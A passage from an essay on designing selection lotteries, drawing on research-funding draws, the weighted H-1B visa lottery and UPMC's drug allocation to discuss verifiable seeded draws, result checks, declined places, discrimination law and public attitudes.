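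CultureBase's *Evaluation of the Unified Evaluation Procedure and standardised CV format* (2024), an outside review for the SNSF, found that an average of 6% of submitted proposals entered the draw. It also found that the draw gave a chance to about one in 15 of the proposals that a simple ranking by average score would have refused.

Several panel members told the evaluators that chance should decide 5 to 10% of grants but was deciding 25 to 33%. CultureBase calls such concerns largely unfounded, but its figure of 6% is the share of proposals that entered the draw, whereas the panel members were talking about grants. If half the proposals in the draw win, about 9% of grants are decided by lot, which is still within the range they wanted. The 6% is also an average, and panels differed widely. On one panel, 29% of the proposals discussed went into the draw. A funder that wants its reviewers'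 trust should publish the figure for each panel as well as the average.

NERC's results show that a draw can do little about decisions made before it. NERC (2025) analysed about 600 applications from 2023 and 2024, of which it had funded about 110. Success rates were higher for men than for women, for white applicants than for those from other ethnic groups, and for applicants without a declared disability than for those with one. With average luck in the draw, the gaps would have been about 4 percentage points for gender, 12 for ethnicity and 8 for disability. The actual draw happened to favour the less successful groups, which narrowed the gaps to about 2, 9 and 7 points.

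NERC then simulated wider draws. Even a lottery among every proposal that reviewers thought fundable could have done little to narrow the gaps, because they had mostly arisen when reviewers marked the proposals. The numbers are small, and most of the differences could be due to chance. Still, the result suggests that if an organisation draws lots only among people its model already scores highly, few members of any group the model underrates will reach the draw.

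Knoke reports in *Everyone is equal in the lottery drum* that 60% of projects in a Volkswagen Foundation programme led to publications, whether the jury or the draw had chosen them. This is encouraging, but the programme funded only 183 projects, some of them before the lottery began in 2017. With so few, chance could easily produce or hide a difference of 10 percentage points. The drawn projects had also passed a review, so the result is not evidence about people whom reviewers would have rejected.

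The "Freiraum" programme holds its draw before any review. In 2024 it received 5,792 eligible outlines of up to 1,500 characters and drew 500, whose applicants could submit a full proposal. Reviewers then chose 152 of the 461 proposals that arrived. An eligible applicant had an 8.6% chance of being drawn and a 2.6% chance of a grant. Luebber, Krach and colleagues (2025), in *Lottery before peer review is associated with increased female representation*, estimate that writing and reviewing applications cost €4.2 million, and would have cost €13.1 million if everyone willing to write a full proposal had done so.

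Women received 38% of the grants in 2022, when the programme reviewed proposals in order of arrival, and 47% in both 2023 and 2024, when it drew lots. Because the lottery replaced a first-come, first-served system, the comparison can't show how it would perform against ordinary peer review. The increase for 2024 could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 18 percentage points.

Most organisations that use predictive models would not make these savings, because scoring one more person from existing records costs almost nothing. An employer that asks every applicant for a work sample or a long interview could make them.

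The UK Metascience Unit is a government team that studies how research funding works. Its *A year in metascience (2025)* (2025) draws on the unit's own trials and simulations, and argues that the evidence so far is too weak to call partial randomisation a highly effective tool. This is to be expected for draws confined to a few proposals near the funding line, since they change few decisions. The conclusion is less clearly true of wide draws like the British Academy's, which may mainly affect who applies.

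### Odds weighted by pay and by school grades

The United States limits the number of new H-1B visas, which let employers hire skilled foreign workers. When too many people registered, it used to hold a lottery with equal odds. The Department of Homeland Security's *Weighted Selection Process for Registrants and Petitioners* (2025), a final rule published in the Federal Register on 29 December 2025, replaced this with a weighted lottery. The government assigns each job one of four wage levels. According to the law firm Fredrikson (2025), a worker is entered in the draw once at level I, twice at level II, three times at level III and four times at level IV.

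The first H-1B draw under the wage-weighted rule was due by the end of March 2026, according to Greenberg Traurig's *USCIS Finalizes Wage Weighted H-1B Cap Selection Rule, Effective Feb. 27, 2026*. The Department of Homeland Security says the rule will generally favour higher-skilled and higher-paid workers while keeping a chance for workers at every wage level.

Suppose 250 people at each level compete for the 250 places in the running example. With such weights, their chances are about 11%, 21%, 30% and 38%, from the lowest level to the highest, compared with 25% for everyone in an equal draw. People at the lowest level lose more than half their chance. Fredrikson expects the rule to make companies significantly less likely to hire international students who have just graduated from US universities.

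The number of entries matches the number of the wage level, but that is no reason to think that a level IV worker has a claim, in Broome's sense, four times as strong as a level I worker's. An organisation that groups its scores into bands and gives each band a set number of tickets should be able to explain why it chose those numbers.

Dutch medical schools used a lottery weighted by school grades for decades, until 2017. In the 1990s an applicant with an average of 9.6 out of 10 lost the draw. After a public outcry, the government guaranteed places to applicants with an average of 8 or more, which turned the scheme into a partial lottery. Dutch law now allows universities to draw lots again.

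Anyone planning a weighted lottery across the whole pool should expect a case like this. In the large example used earlier to compare schemes, the top scorer loses 55% of the time. It is better to decide before the draw whether that is acceptable than to change the rules after a newspaper reports her loss.

### Closing the list

Anyone who can change the list of entrants after the draw can change who wins. The British Academy's *BA/Leverhulme Small Research Grant Scheme Guidance 2025-2026* (2025) allows no changes to applications after the closing date. UPMC also refused to make exceptions for lower-risk patients or to give out the drug outside the lottery, so a well-connected patient could not get it by asking.

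Before people apply, the organisation should publish the eligibility rule, how many places it will fill by rank and how many by lot, and how it will turn scores into odds. After scoring the applicants, it should record each person's probability of selection before the draw and tell them what it is.

The list must also contain each person only once, unless the published rules say otherwise. In an equal draw for 250 places among 1,000 people, a second entry would raise a person's chance from 25% to about 44%. The H-1B lottery was open to this problem because several employers can register the same worker. The National Law Review's *DHS Announces Final Rule Establishing Weighted Selection Process for Cap-Subject H-1B Petitions* (2025) notes that the government moved to a system centred on the worker in 2024. Under the new weighted selection rule, the government counts each worker once towards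 the limit, however many employers register her.

An agency can do the same by matching entries on an identifier that people can't easily change, such as a national insurance number, and checking near matches by hand. It should remove duplicates before the draw, because if it waits until one of them wins, the person has already had two chances.

### A draw that other people can repeat

UPMC used an online random number generator while two members of its allocation team watched. The Volkswagen Foundation drew its winners from a drum under the supervision of its legal adviser. Observers can confirm that staff followed the procedure, but a rejected applicant who doubts them can't repeat the draw to check it.

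A computer draw can be repeatable because software generates its random numbers from a starting number called the *seed*. The same program, seed and list always produce the same winners. This makes the draw easy to check, but whoever chooses the seed can easily rig it. If an official's friend has a 25% chance of winning, the official can try ten seeds in private and have a 94% chance of finding at least one that picks the friend. The seed therefore has to come from a source that nobody involved can control or predict at the time the list closes.

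A simple procedure is:

1. Give each person a reference number and save a file with everyone's reference number and selection probability.
2. Publish the program that will make the draw and a *hash* of the file. A hash is a short code that a computer calculates from the file's contents, and changing a single character of the file changes the code.
3. Announce which future public event will supply the seed, such as the winning numbers of the national lottery on a particular date.
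4. After that date, run the program once with that seed.
5. Check the results before telling anyone.
6. Publish the file, so that anyone can confirm that it matches the hash and repeat the draw.

The reference numbers keep people's names out of the published file. If a selection probability is so unusual that it could identify someone, the organisation can give the full file to an independent auditor instead of publishing it.

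If the organisation uses systematic sampling, the seed should also determine the order of the list, so that staff can't influence the result by choosing the order.

If three employers with the same applicants use the same program, reference numbers and national lottery result, they will all pick the same people. The SER would then be no lower than under a shared ranking, as with a reused lottery number. Each employer can avoid this by adding its own name and the date of the round to the public numbers before using them as the seed.

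### Checking the result before announcing it

The best-known faulty draw shows why the fifth step comes before any announcement. The US diversity visa lottery gives people from countries with few recent migrants to the United States a chance to apply for permanent residence. In May 2011 the State Department posted the results of a draw, then cancelled them because a programming error had caused about 90% of the winners to be selected from people who entered in the first two days of the roughly 30-day registration period. About 22,000 people had already learned they had won. The department held a new draw that July, and a federal judge refused to restore the first results.

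Counting the winners by entry date would have revealed the error. If entries had arrived evenly, about 7% of the winners should have come from the first two days. An organisation can run the same check on any grouping that should not affect the draw, such as the date of application, the position on the list or the office that handled the form. For each group, it adds up the selection probabilities to get the expected number of winners and compares this with the actual number.

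Some difference between groups is normal even when the program running the draw works correctly. In the partial lottery described earlier, 250 people compete for 125 places with equal odds. If half of them applied in the first half of the period, those early applicants will usually win between 55 and 70 places. If they win 110, the program is almost certainly faulty.

The organisation should write down beforehand which faults would void a draw, such as a wrong list, wrong odds or a programming error, and should not count an unwelcome result as a fault. NERC's draw narrowed the gaps between groups, but with equal odds it could just as easily have widened them. A funder that repeated the draw whenever it disliked the winners would in effect be choosing them itself. If it wants a certain balance between groups, and the law allows this, it has to set the odds accordingly before the draw.

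### Places that people turn down

Of the 500 people who won the right to submit a "Freiraum" proposal, 39 never did. At UPMC, 72% of the winners did not get the drug. If everyone had responded like the first winners, UPMC would have needed about 1,600 offers to use up its 450 courses of the drug.

If everyone has equal odds, the easiest method is to put the whole pool in random order and work down the list until all the places are taken. If the odds are unequal, the organisation can hold a second draw for returned places among the people still waiting, using odds it publishes in advance. In both cases it should set a deadline for accepting a place. UPMC held a dose for a week if a patient wanted to talk to her doctor first.

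A partial lottery also needs a rule for reassigning guaranteed places that people decline. In the open draw described earlier, 225 places go by rank and 25 by lot. If a tenth of the people selected by rank decline, 22 or 23 places become free, almost as many as the lottery started with. Offering those places to the next people in the ranking would not help people far below the boundary, while adding them to the draw would nearly double those people's chances. An organisation without such a rule will probably fill the places from the ranking out of habit.

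UPMC's experience also shows that lottery organizers should keep records until people take up their places. A report that stopped at the draw would have shown that Black patients did better than under equal odds. An agency running a training course should count who was offered a place, who replied, who started and who finished, and look for groups that drop out at each stage. A phone call from an unfamiliar number may be a bad way to reach people whom institutions have often refused.

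### Explaining a refusal

A person who loses a lottery can still challenge the decisions that led up to it. In Switzerland, applicants receive a written ruling that gives reasons and usually states which fifth of the ranking their proposal was in. They can ask the SNSF to reconsider, or appeal to the Federal Administrative Court within 30 days.

Other organisations could give each person her score, whether she had a guaranteed place or entered the draw, her selection probability and the reference number needed to check the result. She can then dispute an error in her record or in how the draw was run. If her appeal succeeds after the places are filled, the organisation can keep a place in reserve and hold a separate draw for it, giving her the odds she should have had. Repeating the whole draw would take places from people who won them fairly.

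### Lotteries and discrimination law

A lottery does not protect an organisation from complaints about its entry rules, or make those rules easier to justify. The 80% standard that US regulators apply to jobs, described earlier, compares the rates at which an employer selects people from different groups. Suppose that 60% of one group and 40% of another qualify for a draw in which every entrant has the same chance. Whatever that chance is, members of the second group are on average only 67% as likely to get a place, which is below the standard.

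Small draws can also miss the 80% mark by luck. If everyone in two groups of 100 has a 25% chance of winning, one group will win less than 80% as many places as the other in more than a third of fair draws. This is why the gap's statistical significance also matters under the standard, and why an employer should keep records that prove what the odds were.

When UPMC designed its lottery, Pennsylvania's guidelines for scarce COVID-19 treatments did not permit hospitals to consider race or ethnicity directly. UPMC instead gave better odds to patients from the most disadvantaged neighbourhoods, which raised the expected number of Black winners from 32 to 39. This worked because 45% of the eligible Black patients lived in those neighbourhoods, compared with 14% of the white patients. It gave no extra help to the more than half of eligible Black patients who lived elsewhere, and McCreary and colleagues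 warn that it would achieve little where groups live in similar areas.

### What people think of being chosen by lot

The best evidence on public attitudes comes from a US survey experiment in Johnson and Zhang (2025), *Predictive Algorithms and Perceptions of Fairness*. In November 2021, they asked a nationally representative sample about a school district with too few tutors for all the pupils who needed one. The district was considering an algorithm to predict which pupils would have to repeat ninth grade. Johnson and Zhang varied at random which of four methods they told each person the district currently used to choose pupils, and asked which method was fairer. The main results cover 4,378 current or former parents of schoolchildren.

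| Current method | Parents who thought the algorithm was fairer |
| --- | --- |
| Weighted lottery | 81% |
| Simple rule based on income and test scores | 61% |
| Counsellors' judgement or parents' requests | 54–56% |

The lottery was unpopular with parents of every education level and political outlook. Most of those who rejected it wrote that they worried it would waste tutors on children who did not need them. One parent wrote that it "may miss a student that really needs it".

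This is a serious problem for anyone who wants to replace a ranking with a wide lottery. But the survey did not cover a lottery among pupils with nearly equal needs, and nobody told the parents that other districts would use the same algorithm and refuse the same children.

The second part of the survey dealt more directly with exclusion. Parents read that the district had adopted the algorithm and found a fault a year later. The algorithm had no earlier grades for children who had moved between districts, so it wrongly rated them as low need and never recommended a tutor for any of them. Most parents who had called the algorithm fairer now opposed using it. Opposition was strongest among parents with low incomes or less education, whose children were most likely to suffer from such a fault.

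Johnson and Zhang's summary of this change combines all four alternatives, so it does not show how many parents would have switched to a lottery. It does suggest that support for ranking depends on people believing that the model can recognise need. An organisation that has measured its SER and found people whom the model wrongly never selects should publish that finding when it proposes a draw, because otherwise the public will probably compare the lottery with a model they assume works.

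People who have dealt with real lotteries are more evenly divided. Among "Freiraum" applicants who answered a survey, 50% preferred the lottery and 48% preferred ordinary peer review. They liked the smaller workload, but only 35% thought the lottery was fairer. Reviewers were also split almost equally.

In Switzerland, most applicants, outside reviewers and panel members supported drawing lots at the funding line if the SNSF did it well. One panel member said that without a lottery "you are really going to invent arguments to reject". A minority felt that panels were giving up their responsibility by leaving a decision to luck. The Swiss respondents were judging a draw among proposals that experts could barely tell apart, which may explain why they were much more favourable than the American parents.

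Support was even higher in the Volkswagen Foundation's survey, where 92% of the researchers who responded valued the lottery for promoting equal opportunities, but all of them had won grants. The views of applicants who lost matter more, and much less is known about them. Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025) reports the British Academy's chief executive as saying that rejected applicants accept the outcome more readily than before, though this is the impression of someone who runs a lottery. An organisation could test it by asking applicants who lost its own draw, and those it rejected by rank, whether they thought the decision was fair and whether they would apply again.
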